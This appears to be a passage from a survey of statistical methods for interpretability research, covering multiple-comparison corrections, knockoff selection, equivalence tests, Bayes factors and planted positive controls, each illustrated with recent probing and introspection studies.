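All four procedures check whether any individual test is strong enough. A pooled test instead combines the evidence from all the tests to check whether the set as a whole contains more signal than chance would produce. One simple version squares each test's z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and sums the squares.

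In the earlier example, 100 independent directions are each shifted by d = 0.2, with 50 prompts per group, so each z-value has a true mean of 1. With no effect, the sum of the squared z-values would average 100 and exceed 124 only 5% of the time. With the effect, the sum averages 200, and the pooled test detects the effect more than 99% of the time. Bonferroni correction, with a per-direction threshold of 0.0005, detects at least one of the 100 directions only about 48% of the time.

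The result reverses if one direction has d = 0.8 and the other 99 have no effect. Bonferroni then detects the strong direction about 70% of the time, while the pooled test succeeds only about 30% of the time because the other 99 directions add only noise. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) makes the same distinction for groups of units in a network. Its default statistic is the largest single value in the group, which has the most power when the signal is in a few units. Its alternative is a sum of squares, for signals spread over many units.

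A pooled test can show that something in the set differs, but not where. To locate the difference, the paper uses separate data to arrange a layer's units in a tree, grouping those whose values correlate strongly. It tests the whole layer at the full threshold, then the two main branches if that test is significant, and continues downward as long as the tests are significant. A group containing a fraction f of the units is tested at f times the original threshold. This procedure keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% over the whole tree.

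The fictional team could arrange its 32 layers in the same way, testing all of them together at 0.05, each half at 0.025, each quarter at 0.0125, and so on down to single layers at 0.0016. If the joint test were not significant, that null result would be easier to interpret than 32 separate ones, because the correction would not have reduced the joint test's power.

The paper's simulations used a layer of 32 units, with 200 to 4,000 examples split between building the tree and testing. In one scenario, some pairs of units detected patterns that nearly always occurred together. Testing units one at a time with a Bonferroni correction found these units reliably only with at least 2,000 examples. The tree located the signal in almost every pair even with 200 examples, but could not identify which of the two units held the signal. On a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are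 accessible in different cell types, the tree method selected 112 of 352 units.

Correlated pairs are difficult because the method tests whether a group of units has information about the target *beyond the rest of the layer*. If two units carry the same signal, neither adds much to the other, so both can fail the test even though each would predict the target well on its own. A unit that fails this kind of test may therefore be redundant rather than uninformative.

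### Selecting features with knockoffs

Sparse autoencoders can produce tens of thousands of features, and researchers often want to know which of them relate to a task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to choose features while controlling the false discovery rate. For each real feature, the method creates a synthetic copy that correlates with the other features just as the original does but contains no additional information about the label. A classifier then trains on the real features and the copies together. The score of feature j is

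W_j = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

For an uninformative feature, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative features have W above t. The procedure takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

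Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of 32,768 features at one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at q = 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes in the abstract that about 25% of the features examined carry signal relevant to the task and 75% do not.

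The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, with about 10% of the 129 selected features expected to be false. But that guarantee holds only if the copies reproduce the distribution of the real features, and Enkhbayar built them from a normal distribution, which sparse features do not follow. The second half does not follow, because controlling the false discovery rate limits errors among the selected features, not the number of informative features the method leaves out. The scores suggest that it left out some. The 383 unselected features had an average W of 0.011. If all of them were uninformative, removing only the highest scores should have pushed the average of the rest below zero.

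Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, so an informative feature can be missed if it has a duplicate, as in the hierarchical test. When features correlate strongly, each knockoff closely resembles its original and the method loses power. Uninformative features are expected to get some negative scores by chance, and the method uses these scores to estimate its error rate, but Enkhbayar reads the most negative scores as a sign that those features are "actively misleading".

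### Tests that cannot pass

Some combinations of test and correction can never produce a significant result, whatever the network encodes. For example, the numerator in the knockoff formula is at least 1, so at q = 0.1 the procedure must select either no features or at least 10. If a network encodes a property in only three features, the method will usually select none, however clearly they encode it.

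With B shuffles, a permutation test's p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of shuffled results that match or beat the real one, so it cannot be below 1/(B + 1). With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 0.00498. Bonferroni correction across 32 layers requires a p-value of 0.05/32 (about 0.0016) or less, so 200 label shuffles per layer cannot produce a significant result even from a perfect probe. Reaching that threshold takes at least 639 shuffles per layer, and a stable result takes several thousand. A permutation test on the largest statistic across layers makes only one comparison, so 200 shuffles are enough to reach 0.05.

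*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048, but this holds only for a single test. The paper's own comparison used 100 random copies of BERT, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require 0.0042, which no layer could reach. Effect sizes relative to the random networks rose clearly in the later layers, so the lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence that training added nothing.

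Small samples can also limit how low a p-value can go. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) maps which groups of neurons influence which others in small networks. The method suppresses a group of neurons, measures how much another neuron's activation changes on each input, and applies a signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. In the most extreme result, all the changes have the same sign, which has a probability of 1/2^B for B inputs if there is no effect.

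One of Bleher's networks has 8 hidden neurons and therefore 56 possible links from one neuron to another. With an overall error rate of 0.01, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.01/56, or 0.00018. The smallest p-value the test can produce with n inputs is 1/2ⁿ, so it needs at least 13 inputs to detect any link (1/2¹² is 0.00024 and 1/2¹³ is 0.00012). When Bleher used 8 inputs, the maps showed no links, as expected. A reader unaware of this limit might conclude that the neurons do not influence each other.

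Detection is possible with thirteen inputs, but not likely. Bleher calculates that if suppressing one neuron strongly changes another on half of the inputs and has no effect on the rest, the test needs about 70 inputs for a 50% chance of detecting the link. If the change occurs on fewer than about 29% of inputs, the test will not detect it however many inputs are used, because it looks for a shift in the typical change, which is then too close to zero.

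With enough data, the choice of correction may not matter. Bleher tested two hand-built networks with 512 inputs and found the same links with Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg, Benjamini–Yekutieli and no correction. The p-values of real and absent links differed by several orders of magnitude, so every threshold fell between them.

### Reporting effect sizes without correction

Some researchers think exploratory studies should not correct at all. *Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) tested whether the path that hidden states follow through a network differs between kinds of answer, such as explanatory and evasive ones. The study had 20 main tests, covering two small models, five prompts and two ways of classifying the answers. Manson decided against a strict correction because it might obscure genuine patterns in a new area of research. The study instead reports effect sizes and confidence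 intervals, and treats a Cohen's d above 0.8 as meaningful whatever its p-value, particularly if the interval excludes trivial effects. It also requires patterns to appear in both models.

Part of this is reasonable. In early research, a false negative may end a promising line of work, while a later study can catch a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for much stricter statistics elsewhere but exempts work meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Effect sizes and intervals are also more useful than corrected p-values for judging whether an effect could be absent.

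But a large effect size can easily arise by chance when groups are small. With 10 items per group, the standard error of d is about 0.45. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no true differences, the largest d will typically be near 0.95, or slightly higher because the standard deviation must also be estimated. At least one d will exceed 0.8 about 80% of the time, so accepting any d above 0.8 as meaningful would usually produce a false positive.

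Some of Manson's groups are smaller than that. Three language models classified every answer, and one analysis kept only the answers on which all three agreed. For Gemma 3 1B and the prompt meant to produce honest answers, this left 60 answers in one group and 3 in the other, with d = 1.24 and p = 0.048. With all 100 answers, the p-values were 0.555 and 0.310. Manson concludes that imprecise classification had hidden a real pattern, which is possible, but a group of three answers is too small to establish it. The approximate 95% interval for d runs from 0.06 to 2.4, and correcting for 20 tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0025.

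Correcting for multiple comparisons would have removed few of the study's significant results. On the full set of answers, 14 tests had a p-value below 0.05, and 11 of these also pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, including all ten for Llama 3.2 3B. Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 would have kept all 14. Exploratory researchers worried about losing real effects could therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg instead of skipping correction. Each prompt supplied 100 answers, so the p-values apply only to the five prompts tested, not to prompts in general.

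Following up on new data is another substitute for correction, but it also reduces power. Suppose the fictional team has at most 100 prompts per group, and the property shifts one of 32 independent layers by d = 0.5. If the team tests all layers on all the prompts with Bonferroni, it finds the right layer about 65% of the time. If it screens the layers on half of the prompts without correction, then tests the two or three that pass on the other half, correcting only for that number, it succeeds only about 40% of the time. Unlike a correction, a second dataset shows whether the effect generalises, especially if it comes from new templates.

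An exploratory study can reasonably leave its p-values uncorrected if it reports every test it ran and presents promising results as leads rather than findings. Readers can then apply a correction themselves. They cannot do this if a researcher tried 32 layers, three token positions and five directions, 480 tests in all, but reported results only for the best position and direction.

### A record of 141 hypotheses

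*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the results of a whole search, including the failures, on scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. An AI system proposed hypotheses about the geometry of the networks' hidden states, wrote and ran the experiments, and used the results to choose the next hypotheses. It tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds, such as whether genes that regulate each other lie close together.

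About 70 hypotheses had clearly negative results, 30 were inconclusive and 40 had results in the expected direction. Of those 40, about 27 beat their main control, which was usually the data with the relevant structure shuffled. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit, which compared each result with the toughest of several controls.

Kendiukhov's "strict max-null" audit took the maximum over types of control for the same hypothesis. This protects against choosing an easy control. Despite its name, however, the audit is not a permutation test on the largest statistic, and it does not correct for having tested 141 hypotheses. If none of them were true and each had a 5% chance of beating its control, about 7 would pass. In fact 27 passed, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. But the count is hard to interpret precisely, because the AI system built many later hypotheses on earlier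 successes.

Some of the tests also could not have reached significance after a family-wise correction. Kendiukhov shuffled the labels 120 to 200 times, which cannot give a p-value below about 0.005, while Bonferroni correction for 141 hypotheses requires 0.00035.

Not all of the negative results mean that an effect was small. At least 15 hypotheses improved the AUC by more than 0.03 over the baseline but failed to beat stricter controls. One of them improved it in all 24 test settings, by an average of 0.079, but did not beat the control in any of its six combinations of tissue and data split. In such cases, the measure predicted which genes regulate each other, but the control predicted it about as well. The evidence therefore could not separate the hypothesis from a simpler explanation, such as genes being active in the same cells.

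Other failures may come from the reference data. In the strictest audit, the signal held up in immune tissue but not in lung tissue. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells may have more distinct regulatory programmes, which would leave a clearer trace in the networks, or that databases of known gene regulation may be more complete for immune cells. In the second case, the networks could encode lung regulation that the study had no labels to detect.

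## Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A significance test assumes that there is no effect, and a small, noisy study usually fails to reject that assumption. To support a claim of absence, researchers need an equivalence test, which assumes that the effect is large enough to matter and requires enough data to reject that assumption. They first choose a margin, the largest effect that would still be too small to matter. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large enough study can show that it lies within this margin around zero.

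### Two one-sided tests

Donald Schuirmann described the standard procedure in a 1987 paper on whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream equally well. Several recent AI papers cite a practical primer on the procedure that Daniël Lakens wrote for psychologists in 2017.

An effect can be too large in either direction, so the procedure consists of two one-sided tests. Let d be the observed effect, SE its standard error and δ the margin. At the 0.05 threshold, the researcher rejects a true effect of −δ or lower if

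(d + δ) / SE > 1.645

and rejects a true effect of δ or higher if

(δ − d) / SE > 1.645

The researcher can claim equivalence only if both one-sided tests are significant, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test uses the 0.05 threshold. The risk of falsely claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, because a true effect cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

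Suppose the fictional team had chosen a margin of d = 0.2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.556. With 50 prompts per group and an observed d of 0.35, the 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.68, which extends past the margin, so the absence claim fails. No result from 50 prompts per group could have supported an absence claim at this margin, because even an observed d of zero would have given an interval from −0.33 to 0.33.

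Combining the two kinds of test gives four possible conclusions. The table shows one example of each at a margin of 0.2.

| Prompts per group | Observed d | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.74 | 0.02 to 0.68 | Unresolved |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Large enough to matter |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Too small to matter |
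| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Not zero, but too small to matter |

With 136 prompts per group, the team could pass the test if it happened to observe a d of almost exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, it needs a margin of 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors. The value 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the earlier power formula because the estimate can miss on either side, with a 10% chance each way. So

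n per group ≈ 2(1.645 + 1.28)² / δ² ≈ 17.1 / δ²

For δ = 0.2, this gives about 428 prompts per group.

| Margin (d) | Same margin as an AUC | Prompts per group, true effect zero | Prompts per group, true effect half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.528 | 1,713 | 4,946 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 428 | 1,237 |
| 0.35 | 0.598 | 140 | 404 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 69 | 198 |

Detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% power takes 393 prompts per group. Ruling out an effect that large takes about as many if the property is absent, but three times as many if the property is weakly present, with a true effect of 0.1.

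The same method works for the held-out AUC of a trained probe. Only an AUC above chance matters, so one test is enough. A researcher needs about 825 balanced test items to have an 80% chance of showing that a probe's AUC is below 0.55 if it is really 0.5. This bounds the performance of that probe only, and a better-trained one might score higher.

### Choosing the margin

The conclusion an equivalence test supports depends on its margin. The fictional team's data fail the test with a margin of d = 0.2 but pass with a margin of 0.74, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.70. The team could therefore say that projecting onto its chosen direction would be too weak for a monitor that needs an AUC of 0.70, but not that the model doesn't encode the property.

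Regulators set the margin in drug testing, but nobody has that role in probing, so the researchers who claim absence usually choose the margin themselves. A developer who hopes to report "no sign of deception" benefits from a wide margin. Choosing and justifying the margin before seeing the data limits this problem. Publishing the estimate and its standard error also helps, because readers can then apply a stricter margin.

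The best basis for a margin is the intended use of the result. Without a specific use, a researcher can compare the effect with the strength of known signals, such as the truth axes in the Qwen models, whose AUCs started at 0.70. Another option is to count an effect as negligible if it is no larger than the variation from arbitrary choices in the analysis. This standard is easier to justify for comparing two methods than for a safety claim, because a signal weaker than that variation can still be useful.

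A margin that is reasonable for one direction can be far too wide for a whole hidden state. A hundred independent directions that each shift by 0.2 standard deviations can together separate two groups with an AUC of 0.92. Keeping their combined separation below 0.2 would require a margin of 0.02 for each direction, and testing against that margin takes at least 42,800 prompts per group.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) uses a pre-specified margin in an audit of SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in when a user objects to its answer. SycEval puts an instruction to answer concisely in the user's objection, and the audit moved it into the original question. This lowered the rate of giving in by 5.1 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it by 0.7 points for Qwen3-4B. The Qwen change was not significant, but Gupta and colleagues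 had committed to backing any null result with an equivalence test or a Bayes factor. An equivalence test on 196 items placed the effect within their margin of ±4.5 points (p = 0.0415), so they call it a confirmed null.

In a similar multiple-choice experiment with 36 items, Gupta and colleagues found a change of −7.8 points for a compressed version of Qwen3-4B (p = 0.10). They call the result unresolved. The bound was ±15.2 points, which they say is wider because there were fewer items. A bound that widens as the sample shrinks describes the precision of a study, so it cannot also define which effects are too small to matter.

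Their margin of 4.5 points is hard to defend as the threshold below which an effect doesn't matter, because they report a 4.6-point drop for Llama, in a variant of the experiment, as a finding. A slightly smaller effect in Qwen would have counted as no effect.

### Bounds read off the data

Every dataset passes an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. Instead of choosing a margin, a researcher can report the narrowest one that the data would pass, which is

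bound = |d| + 1.645 SE

For the fictional team, this bound is 0.68. It is a valid 95% upper limit on the effect size, but it doesn't determine whether an effect that large would matter.

Zhang and Yang read the margins for their null results off the data and call them "exclusion bounds", not declarations of equivalence. They consider a result inconclusive if its bound is wider than any defensible margin. Their failed replication on 33 proposals is inconclusive by this standard, with a bound of 0.43 standard deviations. Their test of identical background facts has a bound of 0.14, which is narrow enough to be useful.

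Zhang and Yang list these bounds next to the minimum detectable effects, which can be larger or smaller. The failed replication's bound was below its minimum detectable effect of 0.59, so the data ruled out some effects that the design could not reliably detect. The exploratory comparison that prompted the replication had a minimum detectable effect of 0.22 but a higher bound, 0.34, because the observed effect was 0.21.

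They also warn that a bound applies only to the conditions tested. In another experiment, a model revised proposals over six rounds of feedback from one judge. The data ruled out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, compared with generic revision. Smaller gains could still accumulate over more rounds.

### Absence at every layer

To claim that a property is absent from all 32 layers, the team has to pass the equivalence test at every layer, but it does not need to divide the significance threshold by 32. If the claim is false, some layer has an effect at least as large as the margin, and that layer has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 32 pass therefore cannot exceed 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

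Requiring every layer to pass lowers power, so an absence claim becomes harder to establish as more layers are tested. With 428 prompts per group and no effect anywhere, each layer has an 80% chance of passing. If the estimates at different layers were independent, the chance that all 32 pass would be below 0.1%, and raising it to 80% would take about 944 prompts per group. If the estimates at every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, about 625 would be enough.

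The largest d the team observed at any layer was 0.35, so the upper limit at every layer is at most 0.68. The team can state that the effect along its chosen direction is below 0.68 at all 32 layers without correcting for multiple comparisons. This claim is much weaker than "the model does not encode the property", but the data support it.

Researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons when they pick out the layers that pass an equivalence test. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have an effect exactly as large as the margin, and a precise study tests them independently at the 5% level. At least one layer would pass by chance about 81% of the time. A paper that reports "the property is absent from layers 3, 9 and 20" after testing all 32 therefore needs a stricter significance threshold for each layer.

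### Bayes factors

An equivalence test gives a yes-or-no answer at a chosen margin, whereas a Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. The Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis, written BF₀₁, is the probability of the data if the effect is zero, divided by their probability if there is an effect. A value of 4 means the data are four times as probable under the null as under the alternative.

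"There is an effect" does not predict any particular data until the researcher says how large the effect is likely to be. This distribution of plausible sizes is called the prior. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, then

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp[ −(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²) ]

The exponential term shrinks as the observed effect moves away from zero, which counts against the null. The square root grows with τ, because a prior that spreads its probability over large effects assigns less to small ones.

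| Standard deviation of the prior (τ) | BF₀₁ at observed d = 0.35 | BF₀₁ at observed d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 10 |

Both columns assume 50 prompts per group. The team's data slightly favour an effect if the team expected a modest one, but favour the null by about two to one if it expected an enormous one. Widening the prior can therefore turn the same data into evidence for the null, so a Bayes factor means little unless the researcher states and justifies the prior.

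Gupta and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 11.89 for their confirmed null, without stating the prior. Starting from even odds, that would make the null 92% probable. Their equivalence test implies a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a normal prior would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to give 11.89. A standard deviation of 5 points, about the size of the effect in Llama, would give only 2.4. A wide prior has some justification, since another change to the benchmark's prompts, naming a specific answer in the objection, moved some of their results by 14 to 50 points. But most of the evidence for the null then comes from ruling out effects that large.

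Bayes factors and equivalence tests can disagree in both directions. If the team observed a d of zero with 50 prompts per group, the Bayes factor under a prior with τ = 1 would favour the null by five to one, although the data would still be compatible with effects of up to 0.33. Gupta and colleagues report a similar case from a test of whether naming an answer matters when the objection already contains one. For the strongest objections, they had only 28 items and a Bayes factor of 3.95, which they label as favouring the null, but the bound was ±9.0 points, twice the margin they used for their confirmed null.

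The opposite happens in large samples. With 10,000 prompts per group and an observed d of 0.05, the effect passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, but the Bayes factor with τ = 0.5 is nearly 15 to 1 against the null. These results are compatible because the Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with other sizes, while the equivalence test compares effects inside the margin with those outside it. A claim of absence usually concerns the margin, so a researcher who prefers Bayesian methods can calculate a Bayes factor for that comparison instead.

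### Does a nonlinear probe add anything?

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used an equivalence test to compare two kinds of probe. The probes predict the tokens on which a language model's error is higher than its confidence suggests. Carmichael scored them by the rank correlation between probe output and the model's error on each token, controlling for the model's confidence and the size of the hidden state. Across models, this correlation ranged from about 0.09 to 0.38.

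The test compared a linear probe with a small neural network trained under matching settings, in ten models. Carmichael averaged the difference in correlation over random seeds within each model and ran the test on the ten averages. Carmichael treated differences of up to 0.03 in either direction as negligible, a margin twice the largest difference found between the three best layers of a model. The two probes met this criterion for equivalence.

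This shows that the nonlinear probe adds little on average under those training settings, but the hidden states may still contain extra nonlinear signal. When Carmichael tuned the neural network's size, learning rate and training time on separate data, the network beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in 8 of 11 comparisons. With one comparison taken from each of the ten models, the average gain was 0.038, with a 90% interval from about 0.028 to 0.048, so the tuned probe would have failed the equivalence test.

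The tuned probe did not undermine Carmichael's main use of the comparison. The linear probe found only a weak signal in three models, and tuning did not raise it to the level of the other models.

Another of Carmichael's experiments shows how an interval can be narrow and wrong. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model, a probe trained on fewer than about 400,000 tokens gave a low correlation that hardly changed between seeds. With more than about 540,000 tokens, the correlation rose to the level of the models with a healthy signal. The narrow interval included the variation between random starting points of the probe but not the error from training on too little data, so an equivalence test based on it could have ruled out a signal that was there.

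### What models report about changes to their hidden states

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can detect alterations to their internal computation. The method alters a model's hidden state while it processes a benchmark question, then asks the model whether anything changed. A matched "sham" run uses the same question without the alteration. A model that can detect the alteration should report a change more often in the altered runs than in the sham runs.

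The largest run covered two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and produced 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs with readable answers. Using the model's answer to tell altered runs from sham runs gave an AUC of 0.5007. Ferrara reported the narrowest margins that the data support instead of choosing one in advance, and argues that this removes the researcher's choice of margin. The advantage over chance is below 0.11 percentage points at the 0.05 threshold and below 0.15 points at p < 0.0001. Readers still have to decide whether 0.15 points matters, but that is easy to judge here because no monitor could use such a small advantage.

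The reported bound is surprisingly tight. If each answer were a score without ties, the standard deviation of the AUC under chance would be about 0.39 points, and the bound at the 0.05 threshold would be about 0.70 points, more than six times the reported one.

The likely explanation is that the answers hardly varied. For yes-or-no answers, tied pairs count as half, and the AUC simplifies to

AUC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

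where H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F is the share of sham runs. In a smaller run, Qwen never reported a change, and Mistral reported one in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs.

The published figures can be used to check whether the same was true of the larger run. Ferrara also reports d′, which here is the difference between the z-values of H and F. A small gap between H and F gives a larger d′ when both are near 0 or 1 than when they are near 0.5, so how often the model reports a change can be calculated from the AUC and d′ together. They imply a rate of 2% to 3% for Qwen and about 95% for Mistral. The pooled d′ implies about 33%, which matches a mixture of the two.

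Near-constant answers explain only part of the precision. If the altered and sham answers in each pair varied independently at those rates, the bound would be about 0.27 points. The reported bound is smaller, and the standard error needed to produce it implies that the two answers differed in only about 25 of the 11,216 pairs. This is plausible because the models answered without random sampling, so the answers in a pair could differ only if the alteration changed them.

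The tight bound therefore shows that the alterations almost never changed a yes-or-no answer. It does not show that there were 11,216 informative tests of what the models' hidden states contain. A model that always answers "no" has an AUC of exactly 0.5 and an interval of zero width, whatever it encodes. Ferrara notes that a zero-width interval in an individual test condition reflects a lack of variation, not a precisely estimated zero, and the same caution applies to the pooled bound.

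In the same study, a linear probe on the hidden states at the altered layer distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, on 48 held-out examples. None of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well in either model. Probes four and eight layers later made no errors. A claim that an effect is absent from the models' yes-or-no answers can therefore be correct even when the effect is present in their hidden states.

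In the smaller run, Ferrara also found a signal in Qwen's stated confidence. The model always said that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. Stated confidence separates altered from sham runs with an AUC of 0.647, but a yes-or-no score discards this information.

To check the method, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on 400 random directions to report alterations. On 100 new directions, the copy reported every alteration, and it gave no false alarms in 100 sham runs. This shows that the procedure can detect a clear report when a model gives one.

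The bound also covers only sampling error. Models sometimes gave answers that the scoring program could not read, more often in altered runs, and Ferrara's main analysis drops the pairs with these answers. Counting unreadable answers as "no change" lowers d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.48. That shift of about two points is more than ten times the 0.15-point bound. The shift gives no reason to think that the models can detect the alterations, but a full margin of error has to include the effect of such scoring decisions.

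The study tested eight models, and none distinguished altered runs from sham runs better than chance. The tight bound comes from two of them. The other six had between 10 and 88 usable pairs each, which is too few to rule out modest abilities. The 11,216 pairs come from at most 384 benchmark questions, so the bound is weaker evidence about new questions than its sample size suggests.

### Zero successes in 400 trials

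Sometimes a null result contains no successes at all. The usual standard error is then zero, which would give a useless interval from 0% to 0%. A better bound follows from asking how high the true success rate p could be if n independent trials all failed. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. Ferrara's fine-tuned model made no mistakes in 100 altered runs, but its true rate of missed alterations could still be as high as 3%.

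Ferrara's method builds on an experiment by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, identified the concept and did so immediately. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met these criteria in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

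An independent researcher tried to reproduce this with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, one of the largest open models, and got no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials without an injection. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.75%, far below 20%.

That bound applies to the average over all settings tested, while Lindsey's 20% is for the best setting. The 400 trials covered two concepts, five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. For any one combination, 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%, which is not far below 20%. The researcher also tried other layers and a finer range of strengths, again without success.

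The number of concepts limits the result more than the number of trials does. If each concept either works in a given model or does not, the failure of two concepts is compatible with as many as 78% of concepts working, however many trials the researcher ran on each. The researcher also had to reduce the precision of the model's weights to fit the model on rented hardware, which might have disrupted the effect.

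At high injection strengths, Llama reliably named the concept, but the rest of its text was nonsense. At low strengths, the text was coherent but the concept did not appear. The success rate was zero because a success had to meet all four criteria at once. The data support a low rate of complete successes for these two concepts, but they do not show that the injection had no effect on the model's text.

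## Checking that the test could have found the property

An AUC of almost exactly 0.5 with a narrow interval can also come from a probe that did not train properly, or from code that matched labels to the wrong hidden states. To catch these faults, researchers run a positive control, checking that the test finds a signal they know is present. Ferrara did this with a model fine-tuned to report alterations.

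### Planting a signal of known strength

Usually nobody knows how strongly a network encodes a property, so researchers create a signal themselves. They add a small vector to real hidden states and run the same analysis on the altered data. The fictional team could do it like this:

1. Shuffle the labels among the 100 prompts. This breaks any real link between the hidden states and the property but keeps the real noise.
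2. Choose a direction u of length 1 and a dose α. To the hidden state of each prompt now labelled positive, add α × s × u, where s is the standard deviation of the hidden states along u. The dose is then a Cohen's d.
3. Run the whole analysis, including all 32 layers and the Bonferroni correction, and record whether it detects the property.
4. Repeat with several hundred shuffles and calculate the share of detections.
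5. Lower the dose until that share drops below 80%. Include a dose of zero, where every detection is false.

The detection limit is the lowest dose that the test still detects at least 80% of the time. It is an experimental version of the minimum detectable effect. If the team plants the signal at one layer, along its own test direction, the limit should match the calculated minimum detectable effect of d = 0.80. That is far above the largest d the team observed, 0.35.

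### What a power formula leaves out

When the direction is fixed in advance, planting a signal mostly confirms the power formula. Planting is more useful when the probe must be trained, because a formula has to assume that training works.

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, studied image classifiers that compute "routing" signals, numbers that control how much each part of the network contributes. They asked whether these signals contain information about the classifier's mistakes that its outputs don't, and compared a probe given only the outputs with one also given the routing signals.

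Liang and colleagues first tested the comparison in a case where routing could add nothing, by replacing the real correct-or-incorrect labels with random ones that depended only on the classifier's confidence. A small neural-network probe still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests. The training software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers scored the probes on the quality of their probabilities, so the software often kept an early, poorly fitted version of the outputs-only probe. When they chose versions by log loss, which measures the quality of the probabilities, false detections fell from 50 of 120 to none on the same training runs.

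The repaired comparison was no longer wrong, but it had almost no power. Liang and colleagues planted a signal of about 0.005 nats (a unit of information), roughly what a classifier with 55% accuracy provides on a balanced yes-or-no question. The repaired comparison missed the signal in all 20 repeats in each of two settings. On the same data, a permutation test that preserved the relationship between routing and outputs detected it in 11 of 20 repeats in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other.

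Each repeat used 5,000 examples, enough to put an accuracy of 55% about seven standard errors above chance on a balanced question. A formula based on the sample size would have predicted almost certain detection. But the probes had to learn the signal from the same examples, and they did not learn it well enough to improve their predictions.

Liang and colleagues' results also show why the doses should include zero. In one setting, the original, faulty comparison detected the planted signal in 16 of 20 repeats, which looks like 80% power, but it also gave a positive result in 11 of 20 repeats with no planted signal.

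Planting a signal will reveal code that pairs labels with the wrong hidden states, provided the researcher plants the signal before that step. Annotation errors go undetected because the planted signal follows whatever labels the researcher supplies. If 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, the difference between the group means shrinks to 60% of its true size. The researcher can include this effect in the control by planting the signal first and then flipping 20% of the labels in each group.

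A planted control can also check an estimate that has no detection threshold. Nadaf tested whether a model's loss has an unusually flat bottom along the directions linked to misaligned personas. The method estimates an exponent that is 2 for an ordinary bowl and higher for a flatter one. It returned 2.00 and 4.00 on surfaces planted with exponents of 2 and 4, and almost exactly 2 on the real directions. The result on the second planted surface shows that the method could have returned a value above 2.

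Without a positive control, a researcher can only rule out particular faults. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into programs, reports a null result for one hypothesis. It rules out two numerical faults in the scoring but acknowledges that, without a positive control, there is "no measured floor on what this instrument could have found".

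### Is a model's answer readable before the model writes it?

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and several research groups have trained probes to predict the final answer from hidden states early in that reasoning. Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that the model has already decided. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether the probe instead detects whichever candidate the model is about to name.

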